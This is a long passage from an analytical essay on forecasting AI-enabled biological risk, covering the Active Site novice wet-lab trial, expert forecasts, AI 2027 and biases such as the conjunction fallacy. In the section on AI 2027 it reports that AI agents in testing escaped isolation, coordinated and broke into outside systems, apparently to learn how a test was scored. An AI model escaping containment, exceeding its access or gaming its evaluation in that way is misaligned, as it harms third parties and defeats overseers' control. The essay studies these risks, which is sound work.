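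A scenario can fail a test because an assumption is false or because its timetable is wrong. If written advice can't replace practice with laboratory equipment, better chatbots won't help novices much, and limits on chatbots are a poor use of effort. If the chatbots of 2025 gave bad advice, later ones may give good advice, and governments have only gained time. Finding in a single year that chatbots gave novices little help fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires knowing where the novices failed and why.

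### Studies of written plans

The earliest studies, in 2023 and 2024, tested what people could find out or plan rather than what they could make. They included the student exercise that had no comparison group, the OpenAI and RAND studies that found no significant uplift, and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but published too little detail to show whether this was more than chance.

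*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this work and concluded that it didn't support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. Three of the four studies involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, and none linked better information to success at later stages, such as laboratory work. This was a fair summary of the evidence on models of GPT-4's generation. But a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one, and AI companies have long since replaced the models tested. The review's recommendation to run more realistic experiments with clear comparison groups has held up better than its conclusion about the risk.

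### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest experiment of this kind so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks, in four-hour daily sessions, to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. The three core tasks stood in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team chose a virus that can't reproduce on its own, so the work was safe.

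The team assigned 76 participants at random to a group that could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants in both groups got no instruction in the tasks and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

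Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four people in the LLM group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. It also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
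| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the main result, where the groups differed by one person. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests some benefit. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where LLM users also succeeded about six days sooner. But the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among participants who attended nearly every session.

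The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could also have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The team decided on this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

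Too few participants completed the core tasks for the trial to detect uplift reliably. The team had chosen the sample size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group would complete them. With the success rate they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

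The trial still gave evidence about very large effects. Righetti, one of its senior authors, had set the laboratory threshold in his risk model at a gain of ten percentage points in a randomised trial. A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a range from about ten points worse with LLMs to seven points better. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 had not reached his threshold. The comparison is inexact because he had in mind science graduates working for three months, while most of the participants were undergraduates with eight weeks.

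### What the forecasters expected

Before the result of a study on wet lab skill uplift was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasters' median predictions for the share of each study group that would complete the core tasks.

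| | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to measure uplift precisely, but it was large enough to show that most of these forecasts for the LLM group were wrong. If each LLM user had had a 27 per cent chance of finishing, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would finish would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16 per cent, it would have been less than half of one per cent. The overall forecast of 12 per cent for the internet group was much better, since that rate would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven.

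The virologists had the most relevant knowledge but made the worst predictions, possibly because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. They mainly misjudged novices' ability, though, rather than the effect of LLMs. Their two median forecasts imply that LLMs would make success about 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists were therefore closer to the trial's pooled estimate of uplift, even though their forecasts of both success rates were less accurate. There were only 17 virologists, so these differences could also be partly due to chance.

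### Should the risk forecast have fallen further?

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

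A fall of a tenth of a percentage point can be consistent with an error of 22 points about the LLM group, because novices with chatbots are only one possible source of such an outbreak, along with laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists. Suppose a forecaster thought novices with AI accounted for half of the 0.3 per cent. If the trial persuaded her to cut that half by two-thirds, her total would fall to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues found that people revised their views of what novices could do much more than their views of outbreak risk. The forecast was also for 2028, and AI could change a lot in three years.

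The 30 people who did not change their estimates are harder to defend. Some may have expected a result like this, or may have thought that novices added almost nothing to the risk. But the respondents as a whole treated the trial as relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of the LLM group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, their median risk estimate rose to 0.7 per cent. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 per cent. Anyone who would raise an estimate after a strong result should be willing to lower it after a weak one, because otherwise no experiment could reassure them.

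A modest fall was therefore reasonable for the group, though the medians can't show whether each person was consistent. The second round of estimates also covered a much narrower range than the first. The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result.

### Test scores that arrived early

The 2025 survey behind some of Righetti's inputs contains the opposite error. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts expected the LLM abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments fail. Most respondents expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025,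 within months of the survey. LLMs had probably also reached a second listed ability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

These experts had the timetable wrong by at least five years. Such a mistake can do harm because safeguards take time to build. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial wrote about it in an essay for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He notes that filters for dangerous questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and he wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

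Experts in the 2025 survey expected the risk of an epidemic to rise fivefold if an LLM matched the virologists' test score. An LLM did so early, yet the 77 forecasters surveyed later still put the risk at 0.3 per cent, the earlier experts' figure without that condition. The panels and questions differed somewhat, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that the earlier experts assumed a high score was a sign that AI could help people in a laboratory, and that the later group did not.

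In later results on the same test, novices using LLMs beat leading experts but scored far below the latest models working alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the experts scored an average of 22 per cent, the novices 28 per cent, and the models between 55 and 61 per cent. A person who knows little biology may leave out a vital detail when asking a question, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

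### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the Active Site result as proof that laboratory work depends on **tacit knowledge**, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Parts of the trial support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. LLM users also lost confidence in their chatbots over the weeks, while people without chatbots grew more convinced that one would have helped.

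Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation for part of the failure. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, went through the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. One step in that task was to choose the right materials from a supplied set, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 LLM users as succeeding at this step, but many of them had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

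| Stage of the DNA task | People in the LLM group |
|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate in the practical work was only 21 per cent if 56 people reached it with a workable plan, but 41 per cent if just 29 did. The practical work was still hard, since more than half of those 29 failed, but bad advice had stopped many others before their skill could matter. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly double the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got a good plan from a chatbot in 2025 may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

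Rodriguez and colleagues report that LLMs released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, the trial's result partly reflects when it was run rather than a permanent barrier. "Novice completes the laboratory work" is therefore too broad a step for an event tree. An analyst should separate planning the work from carrying it out, because better AI models may quickly raise the chance of success at the first while barely changing it for the second.

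### Evidence on newer models

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. Companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was still running, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so researchers can't repeat it for every release. METR's essay proposes running one about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide.

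A repeat of Active Site's trial would need to change more than the AI models. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, so in these respects the trial's success rates overstate an attacker's chances. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, practise using AI or recruit a trained biologist. The trial also can't show how much AI helps experts, who may gain more from it because they can spot a chatbot's mistakes.

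The closest evidence that novices can do better comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI models as well as the internet. The institute also said its internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (practical laboratory work) with an LLM. The Active Site trial also supports that claim, since four LLM users completed the core tasks, but so did five people without LLMs.

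The gap between planning and practice appears in other studies. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that trained scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

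The strongest models of autumn 2026 also have trouble deciding what to do after an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genetics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually done. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. An expert might supply such a hint without thinking, but a novice wouldn't know one was needed. The test was small, used one attempt per task, and came from a company that works on laboratory AI. Some choices that differed from the laboratory's may also have been just as good.

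OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that older tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday laboratory results are messier, so a model's score on those tests may exaggerate how useful the model would be in a lab.

None of this shows what a novice with a 2026 model could do. In the follow-up survey, the median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7 per cent of the LLM group would succeed with 2026 models and 11 per cent with 2030 models. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. People who had expected 27 per cent now largely agreed that little would change. They may have learned the right lesson about laboratory work, but they may also be repeating the earlier mistake about test scores by assuming that AI models will improve slowly.

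### AI 2027

Experiments can test one step of a biological scenario, but to test a whole story about AI, readers mostly have to wait and compare its dates with events. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published one such story, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional company has AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027. The company then automates AI research, and by the end of the year its systems are far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the systems wipe out humanity.

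In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and the events of December 2027 would happen in the spring of 2029. These dates are only a rough guide, because in the story AI speeds up its own development.

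The grade mostly measures the accuracy of the timetable. For 2025, the story largely extended existing trends, and its authors graded themselves and chose how to combine the measures. The story could be right about its first year and still be wrong about its more disputed later assumptions, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research and that the resulting systems will turn against the people who built them.

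METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain, and it fits the direction of the scenario's claim about research. But the task was narrow and had a clear measure of success, while much of a research project is deciding what to work on and waiting for results. If only half the work in a project goes 1.8 times as fast, the project takes about 78 per cent of the original time, an overall speed-up of less than 1.3 times.

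Events in 2026 tested another scenario assumption. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer-security skills escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

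*AI 2027* first places a comparable danger in January 2027, when the fictional company's safety team concludes that its newest model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The real incidents came about six months earlier, even though measured progress had fallen behind the scenario's timeline. The incidents support the assumption that developers may fail to contain capable agents. They also show that no single correction, such as adding a year to every date, would make the scenario match events.

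The incidents are much weaker evidence for the assumption that AI systems will turn against humanity. METR concluded that the agents in the July attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent that breaks into a company to do better on a test is dangerous, but it need not have any aim beyond the test. The story's worst ending depends on systems that pursue their own long-term goals and hide them from their developers. Investigators could look for signs of this in future incidents by checking whether agents keep acting after the test ends, when their actions can no longer affect their score.

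## Why does a detailed story seem more probable than it is?

*AI 2027* and the Munich story each describe a long chain of events, all of which have to happen for the story to come true. Adding an event can never make the story more likely, but readers often find a more detailed story more believable because the details seem to explain one another.

Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s. They have also found an opposite error, in which people overlook ways a failure could happen that nobody has described to them. An analyst who corrects for only one of the two can make an estimate worse.

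### The conjunction rule

The chance that terrorists use AI to start a pandemic can't be higher than the chance that terrorists start a pandemic by any means, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. This is the **conjunction rule**:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break the rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

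The students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda instead of how probable it was. When the experimenters described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But when the experimenters reworded the bank teller statement to include "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

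Expertise in the subject didn't help much. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, 60 said they had not.

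The experiments closest to threat modelling concerned future events. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Most of the conference participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.

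| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

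Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled its estimated probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first answer an easier question, how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the invasion happened, and then don't lower their answer enough to account for the chance that it doesn't.

Adding a motive can make a story seem more probable, just as adding a cause can. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several things he might have done. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. The Munich story likewise gives KILL-9 a reason to expect to survive its own pandemic, which makes the story more convincing whether or not any real group thinks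 that way.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters couldn't have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each person saw only one version. But this design also means that no individual gave two contradictory answers. Reading about an invasion may have reminded the second group of a possibility that the first group had missed. If so, the first group's 0.14 per cent was too low, and the second group's 0.47 per cent wasn't necessarily too high. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong.

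### Later tests

Researchers have repeated the Linda problem many times, with mixed results. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that 58 per cent of people working alone without a reward broke the rule. The figure fell to about a third when people were offered a small payment for the right answer, and to about a tenth when they could also discuss the problem in groups of three.

In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues published a larger test, with 1,032 participants and a plan registered in advance. They again found the effect for Linda, even when they asked for frequencies. They didn't find it for James, a second character from an earlier study.

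The error is therefore real, but its size depends on the problem and the setting. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that their results can't show how common such errors are in ordinary life, because they designed the problems to produce them. The later tests also used personality sketches, and they don't show whether today's professional forecasters would repeat the mistake made in Istanbul.

### Imagining an event

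Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely, even if people haven't read a detailed story about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. They told students about a fictional disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having concrete symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, rated themselves more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated themselves less likely to catch it. The experiments are old, and psychologists now prefer to see such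 results confirmed in much larger samples. If the findings are right, an exercise about a paralysing virus could raise participants' estimates, while one about a slow failure of laboratory oversight could lower them.

News reports may have a similar influence. In surveys described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), Americans judged murder to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates closely matched the number of deaths that two newspapers reported from each cause, though newspapers may also print what their readers already care about. Slovic and colleagues conclude that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates. They give the example of geneticists in the 1970s who warned the public about remote risks from their own research and soon regretted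 it.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for each possible future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Only one future could happen for each country, so the probabilities they assigned should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to more than one.

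The exercise affected experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, more than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they could see some merit in every story and raised the probability of each.

Suppose an expert gives Quebec a 60 per cent chance of staying in Canada and a 40 per cent chance of leaving. After studying several stories about each outcome, she raises these to 80 and 55 per cent, which add up to 135. Dividing both by 1.35 to make them add up to 100 gives 59 and 41 per cent, so the stories have hardly changed how likely she thinks one outcome is compared with the other.

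If she had studied only the stories in which Quebec leaves, she would have had no total to check, and 55 per cent might have looked like a considered forecast. Participants in exercises such as Dark Winter and the Munich tabletop are given a single story, so they have no total to check either.

### Routes that nobody mentions

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the opposite error in *Fault Trees* (1978), using the example of a car that won't start. One group of students saw a diagram with six categories of cause, such as battery faults and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused. Two other groups saw the same diagram with three of the six causes missing.

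People who saw the full diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other". One shortened diagram left out faults in the starting system, faults in the ignition, and mischief. Moving these causes to "other" should have raised its share to 46.8 per cent. According to Slovic and colleagues, that share only doubled, and people gave most of the missing share to the causes still shown.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

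In *Fault Trees*, people also judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. A threat model that splits "attack by extremists" into five branches but leaves "laboratory accident" as one could therefore make extremist attacks look like a larger share of the risk.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the "other" category. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Such trust would be a particular problem in an official briefing, where the audience has good reason to think experts chose the scenarios carefully.

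In both errors, people give too much weight to what they have just seen. After a briefing on KILL-9, an official may overestimate the chance of an attack like KILL-9's and underestimate the chance of a pandemic from another source, so their estimate of the total risk could be too high or too low.

### Seven steps at 70 per cent

If an attack needs seven independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. A reader who follows the story from one step to the next may still feel that the attack will probably succeed, because each step probably will.

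The attack therefore fails 92 per cent of the time, but stories make this hard to appreciate because the failures are spread across seven steps. The attack has a 30 per cent chance of failing at the first step, but only about a 7 per cent chance of reaching the fifth step and failing there. Complete success is thus more likely than failure at any one of the last three steps, although failure as a whole is 11 times as likely as success. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome produced by one sequence of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways.

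However, 8 per cent may be much too low. The attackers may have other routes, or success at each step may depend on a shared cause, such as skill. Suppose that half of all groups are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance at each step, while the other half have a 50 per cent chance. The average chance at each step, taken separately, is still 70 per cent, but the chance of completing all seven is about 24 per cent.

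| Assumptions | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One route, independent steps | 8% |
| Three separate routes, independent steps | 23% |
| One route, with skilled and unskilled groups | 24% |
| Three routes, with skilled and unskilled groups | 44% |

All four figures are consistent with the statement that "each of seven steps has a 70 per cent chance".

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 2 per cent chance, which is roughly the chance of surviving all six if each is 50 per cent. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but critics thought the method was partly to blame.

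The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the **multiple-stage fallacy**. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument, which has three parts:

1. Analysts should estimate each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded. Even those who know this find it hard to change their view enough, because they are only imagining the earlier successes.
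2. They may treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
3. People prefer probabilities near the middle of the range, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

The example of skilled and unskilled groups illustrates the first part. A group that has completed six steps is almost certainly skilled, so its chance at the seventh is 89 per cent rather than 70. Someone who understands this in principle might still raise their estimate only to 75.

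Tetlock's results suggest that this mistake is common. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised the experts, foxes changed their views by only about 59 per cent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. People who underreact to real surprises probably do the same with imaginary ones.

Yudkowsky used a calculation by jefftk as an extreme example of the fallacy. It estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. jefftk agrees that the method can mislead but says he avoided the main mistakes. He says he estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and saw no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He adds that he wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add stages. He concedes that his first version had too many "other" categories,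 which together gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

He also defends the method in general. Businesses often estimate what share of people will get through each stage between first hearing of a product and buying it, then multiply the estimates. He thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so a long chain isn't a fallacy in itself. But while a business can count how many customers reach each stage and correct its estimates, nobody can do this for engineered pandemics. Seven steps with a 70 per cent chance each give an overall probability of 8 per cent. If the true chance at each step were 80 per cent, the result would be 21 per cent, and if it were 60 per cent, the result would be 3 per cent. The forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial were often off by more than ten percentage points on a single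 stage.

Someone who wants a disaster to look likely can use the reverse trick and list many routes to it. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give a total chance of about 10 per cent. If a reader finds 5 per cent just as reasonable for each route, the total rises to about 40 per cent. Analysts can check for both tricks by merging some of the steps or routes and estimating again. If the estimate changes a lot, it depends more on how the analyst drew the diagram than on knowledge of the danger.

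### Which remedies work?

Starting from **base rates** (how often similar events have happened) has some of the best support. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a tournament that gave some forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The training in probabilistic reasoning, which included looking for similar past cases, improved forecasts more than the scenario training did in the first year. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters' accuracy scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained forecasters' scores.

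This is a modest gain from a measure that takes little effort, though the course taught several techniques at once, so base rates may not explain all of it. Forecasters in the tournament could also soon check their answers. Forecasters of engineered pandemics, by contrast, lack both relevant data and feedback on their judgements, and Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give poor probabilities when either is missing.

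A second remedy is to write the story of how the attack fails as well as how it succeeds. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to write down a reason why their answer to a general knowledge question might be wrong. Their confidence then matched their accuracy more closely, whereas writing a reason in favour of the answer made little difference. But a seven-step attack can fail at any step, so one story of failure isn't enough. Tetlock's experiment suggests that analysts who write many stories will raise their probability estimates for all of them. They should therefore make the probabilities of success and of every kind of failure add up to 100 per cent.

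Dividing every branch of a diagram to the same depth should keep a route from looking important only because somebody described it more fully. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment with the car shows that uneven division distorts judgement, but not that even division makes estimates accurate. Even division also doesn't help with causes missing from the diagram, so analysts should list as many causes as they can before estimating the "other" category.

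Analysts can also reduce the error by changing how they ask for estimates. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had suffered a heart attack than for all men who had suffered one. When the students first estimated how many men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31 per cent. When the question also asked about 100 particular men instead of percentages, it fell to 11 per cent. For a threat model, analysts could ask how many of 1,000 serious attempts would reach each stage. Asking this way makes it obvious that the number can't rise from one stage to the next, though Chandrashekar and colleagues' results suggest that asking for numbers of people doesn't always remove the error.

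Having one team write the scenario and another score it is sensible, because people who have imagined an outcome tend to find it more likely, but it isn't enough. Merely reading the story about Poland seems to have affected the forecasters in Istanbul. The scorers should first estimate the probability of the bare outcome, such as any human-caused pandemic within ten years, and then read the scenario. If they give the scenario a higher probability than they gave the outcome, at least one of the figures must be wrong. They may lower the scenario's probability, or raise the outcome's because the story reminded them of a route they had forgotten.

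### Widening attention

Many scenario writers would say that these criticisms don't apply to them, because they want to draw attention to neglected dangers, not to forecast. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

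The car experiment also supports the writers. People gave too little weight to causes that were missing from the diagram, so a story that adds one can correct that mistake. An official who has never considered an engineered virus may well underestimate the risk of a pandemic.

But the defence depends on what the audience does with the story. Shell's planners tried to control this by leaving out probabilities. Carroll's participants were also given no probability for the outcome they imagined, yet they came to think it more likely. Leaving out the number may therefore stop readers from quoting it, but they will probably still form their own estimate.

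To find out whether an exercise widens attention or only shifts it, organisers could ask participants before and after to list the ways a pandemic might start and give a probability for each. A second group could do the same after reading a list of routes with no story. If the exercise works as intended, its participants should name more routes than the second group, including some that weren't in the story. If they name the same few routes as before and only become more worried about the one in the story, the list would have served them better.

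## What can be decided about events with no track record?

Better briefings and diagrams can make officials less likely to misjudge a scenario, but there is no record of past engineered pandemics to learn from. Governments still have to decide what to spend on defences and how far to restrict AI. They can make some of these decisions without knowing the probability of an attack. For others, analysts can at least work out how large the risk could be, given the evidence.

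### Fifty quiet years

No terrorist has caused an epidemic in the past 50 years, but that alone doesn't show that the risk is small. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. They can calculate how common the side effect could be even though the trial found no cases, but they can't conclude that the drug never causes it.

If an event has the same probability *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a long quiet spell would have only a 5 per cent chance:

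(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. The table applies it to years, except in the first row, which uses the exact formula because the rule is too rough for so short a period.

| Years without an event | Upper bound on the annual risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 6% |
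| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Fifty quiet years are therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to 6 per cent. They also can't reliably distinguish between Righetti's two estimates, 0.15 per cent without AI help and about 1.0 per cent with it. The chance of 50 years without an epidemic is 93 per cent at the lower rate and 61 per cent at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 61 per cent confident in the lower one.

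Most of those years also provide little evidence about AI, because the public has had ChatGPT only since late 2022. Four years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even if the annual risk were one in three.

An upper bound on a risk is easy to mistake for an estimate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point about the safety of physics experiments, where a bound drawn from the absence of past disasters is consistent with a risk of exactly zero. Fifty years without a disaster make an annual risk above 6 per cent hard to defend, but they don't suggest that the risk is 6 per cent.

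The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula that gives an estimate even for an event that has never happened. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so 50 years without an event give a probability of 1/52, or 1.9 per cent, for the next year. But the formula gives the same 1.9 per cent for every disaster that has not happened in 50 years, including impossible ones. An analyst who divided bioterrorism into ten kinds of attack and applied the formula to each would get a combined probability of about 18 per cent for at least one attack.

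*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. An epidemic with 10,000 deaths would be hard to miss, though investigators might not recognise it as deliberate. Failed attempts are much more likely to go unnoticed, and governments may keep secret the ones they know about.

### When the analysis may be wrong

Analysts who can't count past events calculate the risk from a model instead, and sometimes get a tiny number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not:

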